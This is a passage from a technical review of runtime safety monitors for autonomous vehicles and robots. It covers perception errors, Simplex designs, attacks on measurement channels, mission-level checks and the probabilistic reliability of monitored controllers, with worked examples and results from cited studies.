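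SHAIL handles this case by always permitting HardBrake. This is often reasonable in a car, because braking reduces the energy of most collisions and gives everyone more time to react. It is a poor rule when the car would stop on a level crossing, and it does not apply to aircraft. A designer who adopts such a default needs to list the situations where it makes things worse and provide another fallback for them.

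The planner can also avoid many of these situations by accounting for the fallback earlier. If it had slowed the car to 13 metres per second before the wet road, the car would have needed 27.6 metres to stop, and the obstacle 30 metres ahead would have been inside the recoverable region.

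## Hazards the monitor cannot see

A monitor with a correct stopping formula, a well-chosen threshold and a strong fallback can still approve a controller that causes a crash. The monitor's inputs may omit an obstacle, someone may have tampered with them, or its rules may not cover the harm that follows.

### A missing obstacle

Suppose again that a car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road, 30 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 26.3 metres to stop, so the monitor should brake within a quarter of a second. But the camera software misses the obstacle and reports only a parked lorry 80 metres ahead. The monitor correctly calculates from this report that the car has 53.7 metres to spare, so it lets the "accelerate" option run.

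A more elaborate predictor doesn't help when the software hasn't detected an obstacle. A rollout can't end in a collision with an object missing from the simulator, and reachable sets computed for detected vehicles leave out undetected ones. Repeating the check doesn't change the result until the software detects the obstacle, and by then the car may have left the recoverable region.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that traditional monitors often assume that the output of perception is correct. They describe several ways learned perception can fail. It makes some mistakes even on images like those in its training data. It may also meet a kind of object that its training categories leave out, such as a dog crossing the road, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. Fog or a faulty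 camera can degrade the image, and an attacker can alter the scene to cause errors. Many monitors look for unfamiliar images, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

One remedy is to treat the network's output as a range of possible states. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) collect examples of what a perception system reports in known situations and weather. They use these examples to train a second network to estimate which states could have produced a given report. While the car is driving, its controller acts on the most dangerous of those states. For example, if the perception system reports a car 40 metres ahead in fog, and such reports have come from true distances between 28 and 45 metres,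 the controller acts as if the car were 28 metres away.

Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control. In 45 scenarios, learned perception led to a safety violation. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the learned range did not always contain the true state. The method therefore still depends on examples that resemble the conditions on the road.

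*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes two other responses. When vision fails, one system switches to a fallback that uses only motion sensors. Another widens its safety margin as its estimated uncertainty grows, but the margin will be too small if an unfamiliar image does not raise that estimate. The review calls the effect of perception uncertainty on a monitor's guarantees a critical open challenge.

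Sometimes no sensor could have detected the obstacle. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, and a pedestrian could step out 12 metres ahead of the car. With the same brakes and delay, the car can stop in time only from 9.4 metres per second or less. A monitor that checks only visible road users would approve 15 metres per second. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) explains that a monitor must also allow for road users who may be hidden. If the planner doesn't allow for them too, the monitor may still prevent a collision, but only by braking uncomfortably hard. The paper therefore proposes a planner that accounts for possible hidden road users and the monitor's likely response.

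### Perception errors that matter to the plan

Most perception errors don't affect a car's safety, so a car that braked for every one would make little progress. It can safely miss a parked car far from its planned path, but missing a pedestrian on that path may be fatal. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor called SPARQ to tell these cases apart.

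SPARQ needs a separate perception monitor that detects the error and estimates the missed object's position and velocity. SPARQ combines this information with the planner's representation of the scene and a proposed plan, and classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. It can assess about 256 plans at once in 0.024 seconds. If the original plan is unsafe, SPARQ replaces it with one it classifies as safer.

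Chakraborty and colleagues trained SPARQ on recorded traffic from Las Vegas. They either removed a road user from the planner's view or added a hidden one to the true scene. A conventional planner then produced plans from the incomplete view, and a rule-based program scored them in the complete scene. Avoiding collisions was the most important rule, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The neural network learned to predict the resulting class without running this slower procedure.

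Chakraborty and colleagues compared SPARQ with three methods based on reachability. Two of them compute everywhere the missed road user could go and reject any plan that enters that area. The third assumes that both vehicles steer towards a collision and does not consider the proposed plan. The table gives the results for safety-critical plans.

| Monitor | Safety-critical plans caught | Alarms that were correct |
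|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

At the same detection rate, SPARQ's alarms were correct about twice as often as those of the constant-speed method, partly because the reachable area ignores timing. The reachability method therefore rejects a plan that passes through a place the other vehicle could not reach until seconds later. In one example, SPARQ found a lane change that avoided the missed vehicle, while the reachability method accepted only a complete stop.

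SPARQ missed 8% of the safety-critical plans, compared with 1% for the method that allows changing speed. A developer who cares mainly about missed failures might prefer that more cautious method. A reachability method should in principle miss none, but the scoring program used a different model of how vehicles move, so the labels included some collisions that were impossible under the reachability model.

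The larger limitation is that SPARQ received the missed road user's position and velocity in every test. The results show how well it assesses the consequences of a known error, but not whether a car would detect the error. Chakraborty and colleagues also leave new cities and unfamiliar driving behaviour for future work.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one way to detect such errors. Its monitor compares the outputs of several perception models inside a zone around the vehicle. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor ignores objects outside the zone and raises an alarm if the models disagree by more than a set tolerance. The zone serves a similar purpose to SPARQ's classification but is less precise because it does not evaluate a particular plan. If every model misses the same cyclist, the monitor cannot detect the error because the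 models agree. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually because one shared failure can disable several of them.

### Learned and verified perception

A second detector is more useful if it works on a different principle from the first. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the Simplex architecture to perception. A neural network handles normal driving, while a simple geometric program checks for obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If the network misses an obstacle that the program detects, the safety layer stops the car.

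Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres high once it is 30 metres away. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car can stop within that distance from 16.2 metres per second. For an obstacle 0.5 metres high, the guaranteed distance falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 10.7 metres per second. The guarantee therefore limits the car's speed, and it does not cover obstacles too low to satisfy the formula.

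The detection program in Perception Simplex detects obstacles but cannot identify them or tell which lane they are in, so the system may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these false alarms by letting the two layers exchange information.

The safety layer can report the missed obstacle to the planner and request a new action. It then checks the new action and brakes if that is also unsafe. This preserves the guarantee because only actions that pass the check reach the controls, whatever the planner proposes.

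The safety layer uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Safety engineers usually forbid this kind of input because a fault in the network could then disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues permit it only when the network's output neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. A program that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector would fail it, because an error there could make both layers miss the same obstacle.

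The simulated tests replayed commands the network had given on an empty road, but with an obstacle added, so the network behaved as if it had missed the obstacle. Each design ran ten times in each scenario. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone always crashed, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in an adjacent lane, no design crashed, but they differed in how often they finished the route.

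| Design | Routes finished past an obstacle in an adjacent lane | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

A run ended as soon as emergency braking brought the car to a standstill, so these figures exaggerate the effect of a stop that a real car could recover from. The network in this simulator could not accept new constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested sending constraints to the planner in a different simulator. There, the planner received the obstacle's location and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs, mostly by changing lanes before the safety layer had to brake.

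The proof covers stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the car, but not a cyclist crossing its path. It assumes that the sensors work and that only obstacle detection is faulty. Synergistic Simplex also uses lane information. If the network misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane boundary, the system may only release the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is less safe than its predecessor when both kinds of detection fail, and accept this in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

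The condition for using the network's output also does not rule out failures with a common cause. Lane and obstacle detection can be independent in that neither uses the other's result, yet still depend on the same camera or the same earlier layers of a network, so glare could affect both at once.

### Variables that the sensors do not measure

A perception system can detect every object correctly and still miss a quantity that determines whether an action is safe. Kim and colleagues, who tested the pouring robot described earlier, distinguish two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the sensors do not reveal whether the system is already violating a safety limit. In a prediction gap, they reveal a violation once it happens but do not give enough information to predict it.

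To study estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 degrees Celsius. They trained a world model, a safety predictor and a fallback with an ordinary colour camera, then trained a second version that also used an infrared camera. In 20 trials with each, the version with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the camera-only version lifted it three times.

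The camera shows when wax has visibly melted, but this is a poor measure of temperature. To quantify the difference, Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each sensor removes:

I(Y;X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the current state is safe, and I(Y;X) is the part of it that the observation X removes. The ratio I(Y;X)/H(Y) is 0 for a sensor that removes none of the uncertainty and 1 for one that removes all of it. It was 0.22 for the colour camera and 0.80 for the infrared camera. Their ordinary accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, because a predictor can score well by recognising the more common label. Averaging the separate accuracies for safe and unsafe states gave 63% and 98%.

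Kim and colleagues also trained a version that used only the colour camera as input but had to predict the infrared image during training. This version lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The extra training could not add information to the colour image, and the ratio was still only 0.15, but the training did improve the world model's predictions of what each action would do. The original camera-only model sometimes predicted that the wax would overheat even while the robot was lifting the pan, which gave its fallback little basis for choosing that action.

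The version of the robot that had infrared only in training still intervened earlier and less consistently than the version with an infrared camera in operation. On a scale where 0.75 marked overheating, it intervened at an average of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.70 and 0.07 for the version with the camera. A fallback can therefore learn what to do from additional sensors during training, but the robot may still need those sensors in operation to avoid unnecessary interventions.

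The pouring task is an example of a prediction gap. The colour camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, so a test of its ability to recognise spills would have found almost nothing wrong. But the camera could not show in advance whether the bottle was full. This is why the camera-only monitor stopped many harmless pours and why the touch sensor helped.

### Corrupted measurements

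The sensors in these examples are inadequate, but nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a monitor for a mobile phone network, where some measurements come from phones that an attacker may control. A learned controller manages the load on the network's cells, and the monitor must hand control to a fallback before a cell overloads.

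Engineers can measure the rate of random errors. If a distance sensor has independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The monitor can add a margin for the remaining error and calculate how often that margin will be too small. But an attacker can choose the errors and make all 16 readings wrong in the same direction. Averaging then does not remove the error, and a failure rate from past data does not limit future errors.

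The monitor may still be able to infer the true value from its other measurements. Suppose three sensors each measure the distance to the same obstacle, and at most one is corrupt. If two report 30 metres and one reports 80, the true distance is 30. If there are only two sensors, and one reports 30 and the other 80, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but cannot determine which.

Al-Eryani proves a general version of this condition. If an attacker may control any q measurement channels, the monitor must still be able to determine the safety-relevant state after losing any 2q of them. For example, if an attacker may control one of three distance sensors, q is 1, and the sensor left after removing any two is enough to determine that state. In a real network, the channels measure different quantities over time, and the monitor relates them using a model of how load moves between cells.

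The condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that intervenes only when the system has left a predefined safe operating region. The proof assumes noise-free measurements, a known linear model, a fixed set of corrupt channels and no delay in switching. If the measurements also contain random noise, the condition is still necessary, but even when it is met, the monitor's statistical test leaves a small probability of error.

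Without enough reliable measurements, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical data, and no algorithm can tell them apart, however much computing power or training data it has. The monitor can still preserve safety by considering every state that fits the measurements and switching to the fallback controller whenever any of them is too close to danger. However, an attacker can then force this switch, so the network stays safe but loses performance.

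Al-Eryani describes two ways to weaken the requirement. First, the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines safety. In a simulated six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if it had to protect every cell, two if only one cell mattered, and three if the limit applied to the total load. Second, designers can add measurements that an attacker cannot influence. In the same network, three trusted counters were enough to determine the state, so the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six untrusted channels. Checking the sender's identity does not make a channel trusted in this sense, because an authentic device can still send misleading data.

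The argument about identical measurements also applies to vehicles and robots. The pouring robot with only a camera faced a similar choice between safety and performance, even though no one was attacking it. The numbers from the phone network do not carry over, and neither does the exact theorem, because a car's motion is not linear and a camera image is not a simple measurement of a fixed list of variables. Car designers should still separate inputs that outsiders can influence from inputs that they cannot. If another vehicle reports by radio that a hidden side road is empty, the monitor should not permit a higher speed based on that message alone.

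### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

Even with perfect information, a monitor checks only the conditions in its specification. Suppose a delivery vehicle has enough fuel for 10 kilometres and must travel 4 kilometres to a required checkpoint, then 5 more to its destination. A faulty planner selects a detour that adds 2 kilometres. The vehicle will run out of fuel before it arrives, but a collision monitor would not intervene because the road is clear and the vehicle never comes close to a collision.

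*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor for this kind of fault. It stores the required checkpoints, the destination, the restricted areas and the remaining fuel. When the planner issues a command, the monitor predicts the vehicle's position and mission progress several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted state is too close to a collision or the road edge, enters a restricted area, or makes the mission impossible. A fallback then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

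Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor on a simulated motorway. They introduced planner faults that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted too much fuel. Some faults persisted and others partly cleared up. One comparison method was a Simplex monitor adapted from Simplex-Drive, a system that Chen, Sun and colleagues published in 2022. This monitor protects the vehicle from collisions but has no information about the mission. They ran each method 108 times.

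| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted area | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex-Drive baseline | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Collision prediction only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

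The Simplex-Drive baseline could not have detected these faults because its specification left out the mission rules, so its score of zero is not evidence that the Simplex architecture itself is unsuitable. With mission rules but no prediction, the monitor detected many faults but often acted too late, so the system completed no more missions. Prediction without mission rules gained only four percentage points, so the improvement to 73% required both.

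The monitor also worked with a different planner, a neural network trained for ordinary motorway driving. The network completed 28% of 36 missions without a monitor, 25% with collision protection, and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

Extending the monitor's lookahead from one step to four raised the mission completion rate from 52% to 72% and reduced fallback activations from about 17 per run to about five. Looking eight steps ahead raised the completion rate only to 73%. In tests without planner faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands. This false alarm rate rose to 11% at six steps and then fell to 2% at eight. The irregular pattern may be due to chance, because the completion rates in these tests are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs.

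Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which their monitor failed. The fallback activated in all of them but didn't save the mission, and detection was late or absent in only nine. They conclude that recovery is now the main weakness. Slowing down may prevent a collision, but it doesn't take the vehicle back to a checkpoint it has missed. *Physical AI* also distinguishes stopping safely from being able to finish the task. In 24 of the 30 runs, the vehicle also violated a platform safety limit.

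### Checks for the planner and the controller

A collision check belongs at the controller level because collision risk can change within a fraction of a second. It should run at every time step, whatever the planner has chosen, and be able to activate the fallback immediately. The monitor should also check the distance to the road edge and how closely the controller follows its planned path at this level.

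The low-level controller usually lacks the route, map and fuel data needed to tell whether the vehicle can still reach a checkpoint. The planner's gate should therefore check that the checkpoint is reachable before it permits an option, and check again if the vehicle falls behind its plan. If the check fails, the monitor should refuse the option or hand control back to the planner for a new route. It should not trigger emergency braking, which would be dangerous if the vehicle were short of fuel on a clear motorway.

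| Check | Level | When it runs | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision or road edge | Controller | At every time step | Activate the fallback |
| Deviation from the planned path | Controller | At every time step | Correct it, or activate the fallback |
| Restricted area | Both | Before an option starts and near the boundary | Choose another route, or stop before the boundary |
| Checkpoints and remaining fuel | Planner | Before an option starts and when progress changes | Refuse the option or replan |

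Both the planner and the controller's monitor need to check for restricted areas. The planner should choose a route that avoids them, but a vehicle on a permitted route can still drift across the boundary. The controller's monitor can treat the boundary like a wall when it computes a reachable set. If the two levels conflict, avoiding a collision should usually take priority over the mission. A vehicle that has to leave its route to avoid a pedestrian can replan a route to its checkpoint afterwards.

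## How reliable the monitored system is as a whole

A vehicle with a runtime monitor can have an accident in three ways. The controller may create a hazard that the monitor misses. The monitor may detect the hazard too late or in a situation where the fallback cannot prevent the accident. Or the monitor may raise a false alarm and trigger a fallback that causes an accident, for example when a car brakes hard on a clear road and is hit from behind. The vehicle's accident rate is the sum of the rates of all three, so good results for the controller or the monitor alone are weak evidence that the vehicle is safe.

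### Adding up the accidents

The calculation is simplest per demand, which is one occasion on which the vehicle has to act safely, such as one entry to a roundabout. Let h be the probability that the controller creates a hazard, meaning a situation that ends in an accident unless something intervenes. The monitor misses a share m of these hazards, and the fallback fails in a share f of those the monitor detects. When there is no hazard, the monitor raises a false alarm with probability a, and a false alarm leads to an accident with probability d. Then

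P(accident) = hm + h(1 − m)f + (1 − h)ad

With h = 0.001, m = 0.1, f = 0.02, a = 0.05 and d = 0.0001, this gives

0.0001 + 0.000018 + 0.000005 ≈ 0.00012

The controller alone would have an accident with probability 0.001, so the monitor and fallback together prevent about 88% of accidents. Missed failures cause most of the remaining accidents, so a better predictor would help more than a better fallback. False alarms cause few accidents only because unneeded fallbacks are almost harmless in this example. If one in 57 caused an accident, false alarms would cause as many accidents as the monitor prevents.

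Now suppose that developers retrain the controller, and it creates hazards on only 0.0004 of demands, 60% fewer than before. The remaining hazards may be harder for the monitor to detect. If the monitor misses half of them, the car's accident probability rises by 70%, to about 0.00021, even though the controller is safer.

| Per million demands | Original controller | Retrained, if the miss rate stayed at 10% | Retrained, with a miss rate of 50% |
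|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards the controller creates | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Accidents from missed hazards | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Accidents after detection, when the fallback fails | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| Accidents from unneeded fallbacks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All accidents | 123 | 52 | 209 |

The car becomes less safe here only because the retrained controller fails in new ways. The monitor now misses 200 hazards per million demands, up from 100, so at least 100 of the missed hazards must be new. If retraining had only removed 600 hazards that the monitor would have caught, the miss rate would have risen to 25%, but accidents would have fallen from 123 to 111. For example, a retrained car might stop running into queues, which its monitor detects easily, but start entering small gaps in crossing traffic, which its monitor judges badly.

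### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed this effect in simulated city driving (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). A neural network drove the car, and a monitor triggered emergency braking when an obstacle ahead came too close. The monitor used a separate lidar and conventional software to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles.

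Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then repeated the recorded trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the two runs would not have been comparable.

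They define the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevents. In the notation above, coverage is (1 − m)(1 − f), because the monitor has to detect the hazard and the brakes then have to stop the car in time. The table compares C2 and C5, the two safest versions without a monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
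|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, C5 was safer than C2 at every level of traffic, but with the monitor it was less safe. The average crash rate with the monitor was 13% higher for C5 than for C2, at 0.174 per kilometre compared with 0.154. A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same with C5 would have predicted a rate of 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

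Further training did not always have this effect. Between C1 and C2, coverage stayed the same in default traffic and the monitored car's crash rate fell by almost half. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, but do not estimate how common it is. They trained one network once, and even its best version crashed every few kilometres, so a mature product might behave differently. They also give no margins of error. The 4% rise in default traffic could be due to chance, although the results at all four levels were in the same direction.

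Coverage combines missed hazards with hazards that the monitor detected too late, so the published figures do not show which became more common. The experiment also leaves out accidents from false alarms, because the monitor could brake only just before a crash. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, though they may have been clustered. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable and probably dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues note that other drivers often hit some autonomous test vehicles from behind after those vehicles brake hard.

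### Correlated failures

Multiplying the controller's hazard rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the system's rate of undetected hazards only if the miss rate is measured on hazards that this controller creates. If developers instead measure it in staged tests or on recordings from an older controller, the product is correct only when the controller and the monitor fail independently. They usually don't, because some situations are difficult for both.

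Littlewood and Miller worked out the size of the error. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, restate their result for any two safety components, or "channels". Applied to a controller and its monitor, let θ_A be the probability that the controller fails in a given situation, and θ_B the probability that the monitor would miss a failure there. If p_A and p_B are the averages of these over all situations, then

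P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if situations that are hard for the controller tend to be hard for the monitor too. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if the monitor tends to work better in situations that are hard for the controller.

Suppose that 90% of demands happen in clear weather and 10% in fog. The controller fails with probability 0.0001 in clear weather and 0.0091 in fog, and the monitor misses 5% of failures in clear weather and 55% in fog. The averages are 0.001 and 0.1, as in the first calculation, and their product is 0.0001. But the probability that both fail is

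0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.0091 × 0.55 ≈ 0.0005

which is five times as high. Most of the controller's failures happen in fog, so about half of them get past a monitor whose average miss rate is only 10%. If the monitor instead missed 11% of failures in clear weather and 1% in fog, its average would still be 10%, but the probability that both fail would drop to about 0.00002.

Having a separate team develop the monitor is not enough to make it fail independently of the controller, which is a reason to also give it a different kind of sensor. Littlewood and Rushby cite repeated experiments in which independently developed programs did not fail independently. Separate development improves reliability on average, but that average doesn't give the covariance between monitor and controller failures for a particular car, which developers can rarely estimate.

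### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which multiplication is valid. They replace the monitor's miss rate with the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in the United Kingdom, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

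Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. If A works, the system is safe. If B is perfect, the system is also safe. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A p_B

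The last step requires independence, which holds here because imperfection is a permanent property of B's design. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether B's design contains a fault. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the system fails with probability at most 0.00001.

The 0.01 is the estimated probability that B's design has a fault, not the share of failures that B misses. If the design has a fault, every vehicle with that monitor has the same fault.

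This bound would be very useful for a car with a learned controller. If the claim of perfection covers every situation that any controller could create, p_B stays the same when developers retrain the controller, so a safer controller always lowers the bound. Terrosi and colleagues' result was possible because their monitor missed many hazards, and retraining changed which hazards the monitor had to detect.

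In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) p_A p_B

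Here p_A and p_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault. With C = 0.00001 and the values above, the bound is about 0.00002, and half of it comes from common faults. If better engineering reduced both p_A and p_B to 0.0001, their product would be 0.00000001, but the bound would still be about 0.00001. Nuclear assessors in the United Kingdom follow a recommended limit and do not accept claims that common faults are less likely than one in 100,000.

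### False alarms and badly chosen rules

A monitor in a vehicle runs continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound from single demands to rates over time:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M_1 + F_A P_1

rate of false alarms ≤ M_2 + F_B P_2

F_A is the controller's failure rate, and F_B is the rate of false alarms from an imperfect monitor. P_1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and P_2 is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. M_1 and M_2 cover mechanisms that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

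The two claims of perfection need separate evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a P_1 of one in a thousand already reduces risk considerably. The monitor introduces the risk of false alarms, so a better controller does not reduce it. If false alarms are dangerous, P_2 may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that F_B is small.

The bound on undetected failures also leaves out the fallback, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that a larger system will respond to the alarm. In the roundabout example, the fallback fails in 2% of detected hazards. Even if the monitor detected every hazard, fallback failures would cause accidents with probability 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, which is twice the bound on undetected failures.

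A monitor can also cause harm while working exactly as specified. In May 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. One of its monitors was designed to treat roll rates that high as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. It triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays. Proving that the monitor applied this rule correctly would not have prevented the reset, because a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed connection.

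Suppressing false alarms can also hide a real one. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could still calculate correct pump commands but could not send them, so it did not count as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added the condition to avoid false alarms. They would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning with little risk of a false alarm.

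### Why learned predictors rarely qualify

Once assessors see a channel fail, developers can no longer claim that it may be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby write that developers must then replace the channel entirely. Learned predictors usually fail many times in their own published tests. FIPER, for example, missed 9% of robot failures, and SPARQ missed 8% of safety-critical plans. Such a monitor is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, the same as without a monitor. The monitor may still prevent most accidents, but the developer has to measure how many it prevents.

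Even if a learned predictor had no failures in testing, that would not be strong evidence that it is perfect. The best evidence for perfection is a very simple design and a proof that it meets a precise specification. A network that recognises danger in camera images has a complicated design, and developers use one because nobody can write such a specification.

A small conventional program, such as the geometric obstacle detector in Perception Simplex, is a better candidate, but C must still include the chance that the same inputs cause errors in both the program and the controller.

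### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

For monitors that are plainly imperfect, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures of their effect. Each starts from two scores, one for safety and one for progress with the mission, which add up everything that follows from a prediction. If S is the average safety score and M the average mission score, then

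safety gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it)

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with the monitor)

availability cost = M(without the monitor) − M(with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

Researchers often simplify the scores by treating each image separately. The safety gain is then the share of all images on which the perception model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. The residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and the availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects its output. These scores are easy to calculate, but the method assumes that every error is equally dangerous and that every correct rejection prevents harm.

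Guerin and colleagues tested these assumptions in a simulator. A car used a neural network to detect people in its path, and a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car whenever the image had too little contrast or an object appeared too suddenly. The researchers ran 53 drives with different kinds of image damage, such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

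| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor appeared to remove three quarters of the hazard with little drawback. But in simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The car stayed stopped after an alarm, so one false alarm could end the drive. The accident figures are rough, because 15% of 53 drives is only about eight accidents. They also slightly overstate the monitor's benefit, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

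In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from a camera image, and a monitor rejected sites that looked dangerous. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, possibly above a road. The safety gain was 0.805 when measured by unsafe sites rejected, but 0.108 when measured by the safety of the place where the drone would land. The second measure was negative on some images because the monitor had rejected a good site, so an unneeded rejection can reduce safety as well as availability.

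### Three monitors for a runway detector

Combining several monitors catches more errors, but it also adds their false alarms together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both effects for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the range for which the designers specified the system.
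- The image monitor compares the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image with those in the training data.
- The internal-state monitor compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

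| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal state | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Operating conditions and internal state | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
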